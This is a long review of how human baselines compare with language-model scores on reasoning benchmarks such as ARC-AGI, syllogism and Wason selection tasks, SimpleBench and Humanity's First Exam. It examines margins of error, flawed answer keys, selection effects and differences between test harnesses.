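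The workers and GPT-4 answered the same items, which narrows the margin of error. If the sample happens to contain many hard items, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes little. The margin depends on the number of items that only one side got right. When the two sides are about equally good, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of that number, divided by 100. If each side is right 80% of the time and they err independently, they would differ on 32 items, which gives 0.057 again. If they mostly missed the same items and differed on only 16, the standard error would be 0.04 and the margin about 0.08.

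The paper reports only totals, so the margins of error can only be estimated. Treating macro-F1 like accuracy and ignoring the pairing gives margins of about 0.13 for SocialIQA and Cosmos QA, 0.12 for ANLI and 0.10 for Entailer. The four gaps that the paper analyses, between 0.11 and 0.13, are all close to these margins. Accounting for the pairing would probably put most of them outside the margins. The overall gap between GPT-4 and the people, 0.02 over 1,000 items, is well within its margin of about 0.04.

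Sanyal and colleagues studied types of reasoning only in the four of ten datasets with gaps above 0.10, because they thought that noise might explain the smaller gaps. But picking the largest gaps also favors datasets where chance made a modest difference look large. If people and GPT-4 had been equally good at everything, about one dataset in ten would still have shown a gap above 0.10. Chance alone is unlikely to explain four in ten, but the true differences are probably smaller than reported. The selection also means that nobody checked whether people did better on the one-step items in the other six datasets.

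Two students sorted each item into a type, and "the majority vote determined the label", but the paper does not explain how the researchers broke ties when the two disagreed.

GPT-4 also labeled the complete datasets, which gives a partial check on the sample. It scored higher on the complete version of eight of the ten datasets, including SocialIQA (by 0.08) and Entailer (by 0.06), so the human leads on those two may be smaller than reported. But the workers labeled only the sample, and their scores might also have risen on the complete datasets.

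The other models' results give some idea of whether people would also have scored higher on the complete datasets. On SocialIQA, GPT-3.5 scored 0.08 higher on the complete dataset than on the sample, and Flan-T5-xxl scored 0.12 higher, so the sampled items were probably harder than average, and people might have done better on the rest too. On Entailer, GPT-3.5 gained 0.06 but Flan-T5-xxl lost 0.05. That sample does not look generally hard, so it more likely contained too many of the items that GPT-4 gets wrong.

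### What the metric and the answer key reward

A short formula shows how severely macro-F1 punishes mistakes on ECQA, where every correct answer is "support". If an annotator gets a share a of the items right, the F1 for "support" is 2a / (1 + a). Averaging this with the zero for "not support" gives

macro-F1 = a / (1 + a).

At the 92% accuracy that GPT-4 and the workers reached, this comes to 0.48, and even at 99% it is only 0.50. Only a perfect annotator avoids the penalty and scores 1. The formula also compresses large differences in accuracy into a small range of scores. RoBERTa got about 59 items right, compared with 92 for GPT-4 and the workers, but its score is 0.37 against their 0.48. The formula hardly affects the comparison between people and GPT-4, since ECQA lowers both averages by about 0.05.

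Sanyal and colleagues mention the ECQA penalty, but their reference point for the other datasets is wrong. Someone who gives the same answer to every item of a balanced dataset would score 0.33, not 0.67 as they say. The 0.67 is the F1 for the label the person uses, which must be averaged with the zero for the other label. On SocialIQA, where two in three statements are unsupported, always answering "not support" scores 0.40. GPT-4's 0.61 is only about a third of the way from there to a perfect score, and the workers' 0.74 is a little more than halfway.

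The SocialIQA answer key is debatable. In one question, Austin finalizes plans with an architect and contractors and then builds Quinn's house, and the annotator chooses how Quinn would feel. The keyed answer is "grateful for the hard work that was done", and the other options are intrigued by the building of the house or curious about why Austin built it. Sanyal and colleagues accept that Quinn could reasonably be intrigued, just as the campers in their ghost story could reasonably cry.

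These are fair multiple-choice questions, because "grateful" is the best of the three options. The problem arose when the researchers turned each option into a separate statement to accept or reject. An annotator who always recognizes the best option, but in every second question also finds one of the other two reasonable, would score 100% on the original test. On the converted test, the same annotator would get one statement in six wrong and score 83%. An annotator can therefore score lower by drawing the line between "plausible" and "supported" in a different place, even if they understand the questions equally well.

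Agreement among the workers fits this explanation. Pairs of workers agreed on 51% of labels for Cosmos QA and 54% for SocialIQA, the two lowest figures, compared with 82% for Entailer and 85% for ECQA. Checking the answer key more carefully would not help much. Nothing in the story establishes whether Quinn was intrigued, so a checker could not correct that answer the way they could correct a sum.

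### What survives of the 2024 result

GPT-4's lead on multi-step inference is the best-supported result. Combining workers' answers by vote probably raised the human score overall, so a typical single worker would probably have trailed GPT-4 by more. GPT-4 also scored higher on the full ANLI and Cosmos QA datasets, which have the most multi-step items. Its average lead on the two samples was about 0.12, with a margin of error of roughly 0.09 even without the benefit of pairing. This evidence is somewhat weaker because those datasets were chosen for their large gaps and because the workers may have been hurrying.

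The human lead on one-step inference is much less certain. A panel of three screened workers beat GPT-4 on 100 school science items, but the average member may have scored barely higher than GPT-4. SocialIQA adds little support because its answer key is debatable and its items often depend on missing knowledge.

### Whose score counts as human

The scoring rule matters even more in ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language and almost no prior knowledge.

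*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 crowd workers on the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. About ten people tried each of the 400 harder puzzles. On average, they solved 47.8% at the first attempt and 64.2% within three, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. About a quarter of the participants in this part dropped out early. The 64.2% average would be 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

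For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's leaderboard has listed people at 100%. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that they tried out candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and, for the evaluation sets, kept only those that at least two people had solved. The 100% follows from this selection, so no single person needs to have solved every puzzle. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle. On average, 75% of the attempts at a puzzle succeeded, and people solved 66% of all the test grids they tried.

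An online post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, puts the average lower still, at 53% or less on the set used to score models. This estimate is based on a chart showing that about 4.8 people solved each puzzle, and it assumes that nine or ten people tried each one. If only seven had tried, the average would be 69%. The post also wrongly predicted that no system would ever score above 95%.

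Requiring two successes from a panel is a lenient test. If each of ten people has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two will succeed 98.9% of the time. With a 30% chance each, the figure is still 85%. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, participants averaged 69%, but 96% of the 200 tasks were solved by at least two of them. The researchers kept the eight tasks that fewer than two people solved. One involved Kepler's second law, which describes how planets speed up and slow down in their orbits, and only one of the six people who tried the task knew the law.

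ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The foundation again kept only games that at least two people had finished, and describes the test as fully solvable by humans. In the play records from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which cover the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

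The scoring gives 100% a second meaning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a model on each level by dividing the human baseline by the number of actions the model took and squaring the result, with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even. A model with 100% has therefore roughly matched a typical successful player on every level, which most people who played did not do.

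None of this makes the panel scores wrong. If two strangers can solve a puzzle, that is good evidence that the puzzle is fair. But it is weak evidence of how a typical person would score, which is what readers tend to assume the human score shows when people and models are side by side on a leaderboard.

### Current model scores and the test setup

The best models now score well above the average person on all three versions of ARC-AGI. The model scores below come from the ARC Prize leaderboard in November 2026. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3, the human averages are for public puzzles or games, so the comparison is approximate.

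| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Average human result | 64% within three attempts | 66% or 75%, depending on the averaging | about 48% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the human figure for ARC-AGI-3 from the foundation's game logs. The best model scored 0.5% when the foundation launched the test in March 2026.

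Part of this rise came from a change in how the foundation tests models. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write between moves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter.

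In July 2026, OpenAI found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. It scored 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and use a condensed history.

Comparisons across harnesses can therefore mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, who created the original test, as accepting general-purpose settings if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

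Which harness is fairer to people is debatable. Human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thinking from the previous move, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to their situation. On the other hand, the players had never seen anything like these tests, while the foundation suspects that companies have trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence includes a Gemini 3 model that used the tests' number-to-color mapping, although the prompt did not mention it.

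Chance also affects the scores, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each evaluation only once. Small differences near the top of the leaderboard therefore mean little.

### What a human baseline should report

Definitions of the human baseline vary widely, even within a single paper. *VISTA* (2026) compares a system with people on four tests of visual reasoning and games. On ARC-AGI-3, "human" means the upper-median player among those who completed a level. Of the other three tests, one uses a single novice player (a computer science graduate student), another uses the median of the participants who played each game, and the third uses the average accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees.

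Many papers leave out details that readers need to judge such figures. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated how long people had to answer. Without knowing the time allowed, a reader can't tell whether people scored low because the questions were hard or because they were rushed.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers most of these gaps. It calls on developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the model's test. If they summarize the human results with something other than the mean or the measure they used for the model, they should explain why. If they have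 no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

The 2024 entailment study would do fairly well by this standard. Sanyal and colleagues report how they recruited, screened and paid their 35 workers, and reproduce the instructions. But they do not explain why they compared a vote of three workers with a single model answer, or discuss how giving people five options and GPT-4 two might have affected the scores. They also omit the average individual worker's score, which they could have calculated from their existing labels.

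## Syllogisms and everyday inferences: short problems that people often get wrong

Psychologists have studied short logic problems since the early 20th century, and people get many of them wrong. This suggests that the crowd workers' lead over GPT-4 on one-step inferences, which came mostly from school science items, does not reflect a general advantage on short inferences.

The classic example is the syllogism, which has two premises that share a term and a conclusion about the other two terms. Suppose that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. It follows that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists and none of them is an artist. Most people instead conclude that no artists are chemists, which doesn't follow because some chemists may not be bakers, and those chemists could be artists. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) report in *A Systematic Comparison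 of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* that people gave the correct answer only 3% of the time.

### PaLM 2 and people on 64 syllogisms

Each premise of a syllogism uses one of four forms ("all", "no", "some", "some are not") and can put its two terms in either order. That makes eight versions of each premise and 64 pairs of premises. A conclusion follows from 27 of these pairs, and the correct answer for the other 37 is "nothing follows".

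Eisape and colleagues took their human answers from an earlier online experiment, in which 139 people answered all 64 forms of syllogism by choosing among eight conclusions and "nothing follows". They gave the same forms to four sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and prompted each one to think step by step. They filled in the forms with unrelated words, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that knowledge of the world would not help. For each problem, they sampled 30 responses and counted the most common one as the model's answer.

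On the 27 pairs of premises with a valid conclusion, people were right about 50% of the time and the best model about 75%. The two largest models beat the human average, although the largest did slightly worse than the second largest. The models struggled only with syllogisms that people also found hard, and the larger ones solved several that most people missed.

The comparison favors the models in two ways. Taking the most common of a model's 30 responses is a form of voting, while each person answered once. The 75% figure also leaves out the 37 pairs from which nothing follows, where the models were almost always wrong because they nearly always offered a conclusion. A model that gets 75% of the other 27 right and none of the 37 is right on about 32% of all 64. People who got half of the 27 right would score higher overall if they got 19% of the 37 right. People also avoided "nothing follows",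 but much less than the models did. The prompt was partly responsible, since the researchers found another method that could get the models to give this answer.

Some of the models' errors resembled human ones. When the premises link artists to bakers and then bakers to chemists, people prefer conclusions that begin with artists, although the order does not affect the logic. All four PaLM 2 models showed the same preference, somewhat more strongly than people. All four also did very badly on the syllogism about artists, bakers and chemists, and the larger models did no better.

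On syllogisms, Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023 were about as accurate as people on average, but they struggled with some that people find easy. One example is inferring that some A are C from the premises "some A are B" and "all B are C".

### Believable conclusions

Most everyday arguments concern things people already have beliefs about. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives the example "Everything with an engine needs oil, and cars need oil, so cars have engines." The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would prove that a hinge that needs oil has an engine. In a well-known 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

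In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do the same. They wrote new problems, so the models could not have memorized the answers, and gave them to several models and 985 people in the United Kingdom. Each person answered one question from each of three tasks.

The first task used comparisons. For example, participants were told that puddles are bigger than seas, then chose whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. This takes only one inference, and both people and models were highly accurate, even when the right answer contradicted common sense, so neither could outperform the other by much.

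In the second task, people and models judged whether syllogisms were valid. Both tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, valid or not. Validity affected their judgments more when the conclusion was unbelievable, although two of the models relied mostly on believability throughout. Problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models, even among problems with equally believable content.

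This bias can also raise scores. Annotators who accept whatever sounds true will do well on valid arguments with true conclusions, so a dataset made mostly of such arguments could make both people and models look more logical than they are.

### The Wason selection task

The third task was the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

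| Card | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|
| D | Yes, if the other side is not a 3 |
| F | No, because the rule only concerns cards with a D |
| 3 | No, because the rule allows any letter behind a 3 |
| 7 | Yes, if the other side is a D |

The answer is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is a familiar social one. If the rule is that people drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

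Lampinen and colleagues required everyone to choose exactly two cards. There are six possible pairs, so a random guess is right one time in six. People did not do significantly better than chance overall, and a bonus for correct answers made no significant difference. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The larger models generally did better than people and made different mistakes, such as choosing the F card more often. Training in logic may not help people much, since academic mathematicians in an earlier study got fewer than half of the arbitrary problems right.

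Newer models still do worse with arbitrary rules. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 80 problems about obligations, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if blood is spilled, and 80 with arbitrary rules. Every model did better on the obligations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, got 100% of them right but only 70% of the arbitrary ones. Qwen3-32B, given two worked examples, had the highest score on the arbitrary rules, at 75%. The study did not test people, but it cites earlier experiments in which fewer than 10% of participants solved the arbitrary version.

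People may choose the 3 because they are looking for cases that confirm the rule, or because they simply choose the cards that the rule mentions, which psychologists call matching bias. Adding a "not" to the rule helps distinguish these explanations. Suppose the rule is that a card with a D on one side does not have a 3 on the other. The correct cards are now D and 3, because either could break the rule. On rules like this, people still tend to choose the cards that the rule mentions, which are now the correct ones, and this favors matching bias as the explanation.

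Abe and colleagues found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the OpenAI model. It chose the correct second card 55% of the time on plain rules about obligations, and 95% of the time when the second half of the rule contained a "not". There were only 20 problems of each kind, but the difference is large. Although adding a negation makes a rule more complex, these problems were easier for the model because its mistaken habit led to the right card. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, likewise warn that a model's correct conclusion does not show that its reasoning was valid.

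### Recent models on syllogisms

The best recent models make almost no mistakes on ordinary syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 40 syllogisms in four versions each: the original, one with nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Six models were right more than 95% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 99.6% of the time and gave the same answer to all four versions of a syllogism in 99.0% of cases. The models only had to say whether a given conclusion followed, which is easier than choosing among nine options as the people in Eisape and colleagues' data did, but guessing would still get only about half the answers right.

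Poddar and colleagues also measured how much each model depended on believability. They subtracted its accuracy on problems where logic and belief conflict from its accuracy on problems where the two agree. For the four most accurate models, the difference was less than 2 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, it was 46.9 points.

That last figure is probably weak evidence of belief bias. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and their totals imply that this left far more invalid problems in the "agree" group (64 of 82) than in the "conflict" group (20 of 78). A model that rejected every argument regardless of its content would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. The small differences for the best models are more trustworthy,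 because those models were nearly always right in both groups.

Even a perfect reasoner can lose points if the answer key follows a different convention. In traditional logic, "all unicorns are hairy animals" implies "some unicorns are hairy animals", because the first statement is assumed to be about at least one existing unicorn. Modern logic rejects this inference because the first statement can be true when there are no unicorns.

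*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 24 forms of syllogism that traditional logic accepts, of which modern logic accepts only 15. GPT-5 scored 100% when graded by modern logic and 62.5% (15/24) when graded by traditional logic, and it gave the same answer to every example of a form. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, accepted nearly every syllogism, so its scores were almost exactly the reverse. It scored higher than GPT-5 under traditional logic only because the correct answer to every item was then "valid".

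The convention also affects the syllogism about artists, bakers and chemists, because the conclusion that some chemists are not artists requires at least one baker to exist. A model or person following modern logic strictly would answer that nothing follows, which is wrong under Eisape and colleagues' key. But most of the 97% of human answers that missed the keyed conclusion made the plain error of concluding that no artists are chemists.

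Not all recent models follow one convention consistently. In English, Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the modern key 99% of the time when the subject of the conclusion existed, but only 64% of the time when it did not. It therefore assumed existence more often for imaginary things than for real ones, which is hard to justify under either system.

### Everyday inferences

Recent models have also done better than the average person on short everyday problems. These may be a fairer test of people than formal logic, since people mostly use their reasoning to make sense of ordinary events.

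*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) examines abduction, which means inferring the best explanation of something. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something look like part of the act. The participant decides whether the better explanation is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The answer key lists the phone as correct.

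The experiment had 160 such problems and 120 participants, who each answered 40. They were right 78.8% of the time on average. On the problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right, people scored 82.5%. On those it got wrong, they scored 47.8%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. These averages imply that DeepSeek-R1 got about 89% right, so the 47.8% rests on only about 17 problems. But the pattern held across the eight models Arthur tested. The more models got a problem right, the more people did too, with a correlation of 0.67 after accounting for the problem's length. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relationship.)

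Arthur argues that models that had memorized the answers would not have made such human-like errors. That is reasonable, but shared errors can also come from a faulty answer key. Crowd workers wrote the explanations, and others edited them to create the wrong options. If people split evenly on a problem and most models reject the official answer, the two options may be equally good.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found large differences in accuracy between problems that should be equally easy. In one problem, coffee is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and people had to say whether the coffee would get warmer or colder. It isn't on the stove, so it gets colder, and 79% of people said so. When the researchers changed the coffee to stew, fewer than 1% said it would get colder. Perhaps people picture a stew in a pot that somebody is about to heat.

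In the main experiment, 142 people averaged 71% on a range of such problems, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%. Inattention does not fully explain the human errors, because people tended to repeat them. When another 70 people saw some of the problems twice, their accuracy the first time correlated with their accuracy the second time at 0.60.

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models both solve such problems by matching them to familiar patterns instead of applying general rules. They looked for evidence in the attention heads of Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether a problem was about a painting or a mountain. Others responded mainly to relevant relationships, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads made the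 model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relationship heads had less effect.

This is good evidence that sensitivity to content makes Gemma 4 12B resemble people, but it can't show that human brains work the same way. The model was also right only 61% of the time. The most accurate models were less like people because they avoided many human errors, and the researchers could not inspect how the proprietary ones worked internally.

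Some of the human lead over GPT-4 on short problems may have been real but temporary. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, people who could see the text and the question together beat several older models, including GPT-4, at understanding short puzzles, but OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 beat people on the same task.

### Few steps, long thinking

The number of steps in a short problem does not predict whether people will find it hard. A syllogism is about as simple as an inference from two sentences can be, if steps are counted as Sanyal and colleagues count them. Yet people get only about half of the syllogisms with valid conclusions right, while they handle the comparison of puddles and seas easily.

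One explanation, which Eisape and colleagues draw on, is that people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises and base their conclusion on them. Suppose that some artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists. A person might imagine somebody who is all three and conclude that some artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because the bakers who are artists and the bakers who are chemists could be different people. Checking the conclusion takes more steps than reaching it, because the person has to search for counterexamples like this one.

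Arthur gives two valid syllogisms of about the same length. In the easier one, all A are B and all B are C, so all A are C. In the harder one, some A are not B and all C are B, so some A are not C. Both have two premises and one conclusion, so counting steps would not show that one is harder.

Thinking time is another way to measure difficulty. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic and intuitive reasoning, as described in MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The models wrote more tokens before answering the problems that took people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations between human time and token count of 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the task.

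Long response times mean different things when comparing problems and when comparing people. A problem that takes most people a long time is probably hard. But on the Wason task, people who took longer were more accurate, presumably because many of the others had rushed. Longer problems also take more time to read. After removing the effect of length, Arthur found correlations with human response times between 0.23 and 0.55 for the reasoning models. Even the highest explains only about 30% of the variation in human response times.

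A correlation also does not show that a model needs the extra tokens. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made gpt-oss-120b write more reasoning, less reasoning or none on six of the original tasks. Its accuracy hardly changed on five. It also wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. The researchers suggest that models learn to write more about harder-looking problems because their training examples contain more reasoning for such problems. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning budget does not affect how closely the length of its reasoning follows human response times.

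Arthur chose abduction partly to answer this objection, since the form of an abductive problem doesn't show how hard it is. He also found that more reasoning effort raised accuracy on the hardest third of his problems. Vankov and colleagues' tasks may have been too easy for extra reasoning to help. If so, reasoning length would matter mainly for problems near the limit of what a model can do.

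## Elementary questions, repeated and reworded

In 2021, Jang and colleagues found that swapping the two sentences of an entailment item changed RoBERTa-large's answers far more often than people's. They also tested four other English tasks, and people were not clearly more consistent on every one.

| Task | People: accuracy | People: same answer after swap | RoBERTa-large: accuracy | RoBERTa-large: same answer after swap |
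|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 77.3% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 64.3% |
| RTE (entailment) | 79.3% | 94.0% | 74.7% | 59.6% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 85.5% | 98.3% | 94.1% | 81.8% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 80.5% | 98.3% | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 59.3% | 91.9% | 84.4% | 93.9% |

On the two paraphrase tasks, QQP and MRPC, the model was about as consistent as people. Jang and colleagues suggest that learning to recognize paraphrases teaches a model more about meaning. A simpler reason may be that order does not affect whether two sentences mean the same thing, but it does affect whether one supports the other. "Rex is a dog" supports "Rex is an animal", but not the reverse. A model that had learned to treat the first sentence as the premise would judge the inference in the wrong direction after a swap, even though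 the labels still showed which sentence was which.

The researchers also put each label in brackets instead of following it with a colon. People kept at least 96% of their answers and RoBERTa-large at least 90%. But RoBERTa-large no longer classified it as true that a company established in Italy in 1985 was established in 1985, as it had with colons. T5-large, a Google model that generates its answers as text, kept none of its answers on RTE and MRPC. Its training examples had always used colons, and after the change it produced stray symbols and scraps of the input instead of an answer.

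In a Korean version with three datasets, native speakers were more accurate than every model and also more consistent after the swap.

The evidence about people is thin, however. With only five annotators per language and 30 items each, 96.0% on MNLI comes to about six changed answers out of 150. The paper mentions no delay between the two versions, so people who recognized an item could have repeated their answer. When Abercrombie and colleagues tested crowd workers twice, two weeks apart, the workers repeated only 72.6% of their entailment labels, though the items had been chosen because earlier annotators disagreed on them. Swapped sentences and new punctuation are also very mild changes.

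Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 newer models with larger changes to the prompts. They started from IFEval, 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. They turned each prompt into a group of ten by rewording it, adding a harmless extra request, or altering the task or its limits. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it got all ten right in only about 78% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%.

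If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would have got all ten right in only 66% of the groups (0.959¹⁰). Its failures were therefore probably concentrated in certain groups. The comparison is rough because some versions were harder than the originals. For example, "around 450 words" is a stricter limit than "at least 400 words".

### Mistakes in the answer key

A model that scores 95% on easy questions may have missed one in 20, or it may have answered them all correctly and been marked against a key in which one answer in 20 is wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities on fifteen older benchmarks covering school mathematics, simple logic, tables, reading, pronouns and photographs.

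Researchers gave 3,662 questions to several leading models. Whenever at least one model disagreed with the answer key, a person inspected the question. They corrected the key if the question was sound but the official answer was wrong, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%.

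They removed 352 of the 600 questions about photographs, including one that asked whether a baby had socks on, which nobody could tell from the picture. From the other fourteen benchmarks they removed 310 of 3,062 questions, or about 10%, and they corrected the answers to 26 more. One arithmetic problem said that somebody had 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies and asked how many bags of cookies there were, but the official answer was 2. Another problem referred to ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end.

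On most of the fifteen benchmarks, bad questions and labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. The cleaning probably missed some flaws, because nobody inspected a question if all the models matched the official answer. On four benchmarks, the share of flawed questions was higher than the error rates reported for leading models, so those models must have matched the official answer on some flawed questions. They may have guessed what the question writer meant, or seen the answers in training.

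Some real errors remained. On most of the benchmarks, none of the models, which were current in January 2025, got everything right. In one question, somebody without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so this was a systematic error, and a majority vote over repeated attempts would have made the results worse.

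### SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests models on questions that its creators expected to be easy for people and hard for models. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes 213 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, about space and time, social situations, and trick wording. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. A model that gets the same 80% of the questions right every time therefore scores the same as one that gets every question right four times out of five.

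The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%, from nine people. A copy of the leaderboard from November 2025 had Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview first with 76.4%. An earlier reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, had scored 41.7%. In 2026 Claude Fable reached 81.9%. Tabbit, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable's successor, Fable 5.1, at about 86%, but warns that it could not recheck the source. Tabbit also lists Gemini 3.8 Flash fourth with 82.4%.

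These differences are too small to rank the best models against people. According to Tabbit, nine people each answered 25 random questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, and it is probably wider because some people are better at trick questions than others. Claude Fable at 81.9% and Fable 5.1 at 86% are both within 5 points of the baseline. The models also had a useful hint, since their prompt told them that they "always pick the most realistic answer".

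### How Humanity's First Exam selected its questions

A newer test from Google DeepMind both repeats and varies its questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that require the same skill but may have different answers. One original shows a sentence in colored letters and asks for the color of the second letter of every word. Its variants ask about the third letters on a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonants on a whiteboard. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image.

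The researchers collected embarrassing model errors that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions that tested the same skills. Each question had to be easy to explain and require no expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. They kept a variant of a question only if at least one of seven models failed it, again with four attempts each.

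Choosing questions that the model missed can make people look more accurate than the model even when they are not. Suppose that a person and a model each get 97% of questions right, but their errors are unrelated. On the questions that the model missed, the person would still be right about 97% of the time and would look far better. On a second attempt at those questions, the model would also get about 97% right if its errors were random slips, but none if it always fails the same questions.

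The selection here was milder than in that example, since one failure in 28 attempts was enough to keep a variant. If seven models were each right 99% of the time, about a quarter of questions would still have at least one failure by chance. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final results were released after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so their failures did not affect which questions were included. But newer models may share the weaknesses of older ones, and the selection removed every question that the older models answered correctly on every attempt. The scores therefore can't show how often models fail elementary questions in general, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

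The researchers also kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved the original, which reduced 315 families to 251. An audit then removed another 115, almost half of those remaining, even though the researchers had written the questions specifically for this test. Most were removed because a question was ambiguous, the answer key was wrong, or a variant changed the task.

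### Sixteen correct answers

Each model answered every question six times. The researchers' strict score, "family pass^4", requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

They estimate this from the six attempts with the usual pass^k formula. For a single question, six correct answers give 1, five give 1/3, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. The family's score is the product of the scores for its four questions, so a single wrong answer out of 24 reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

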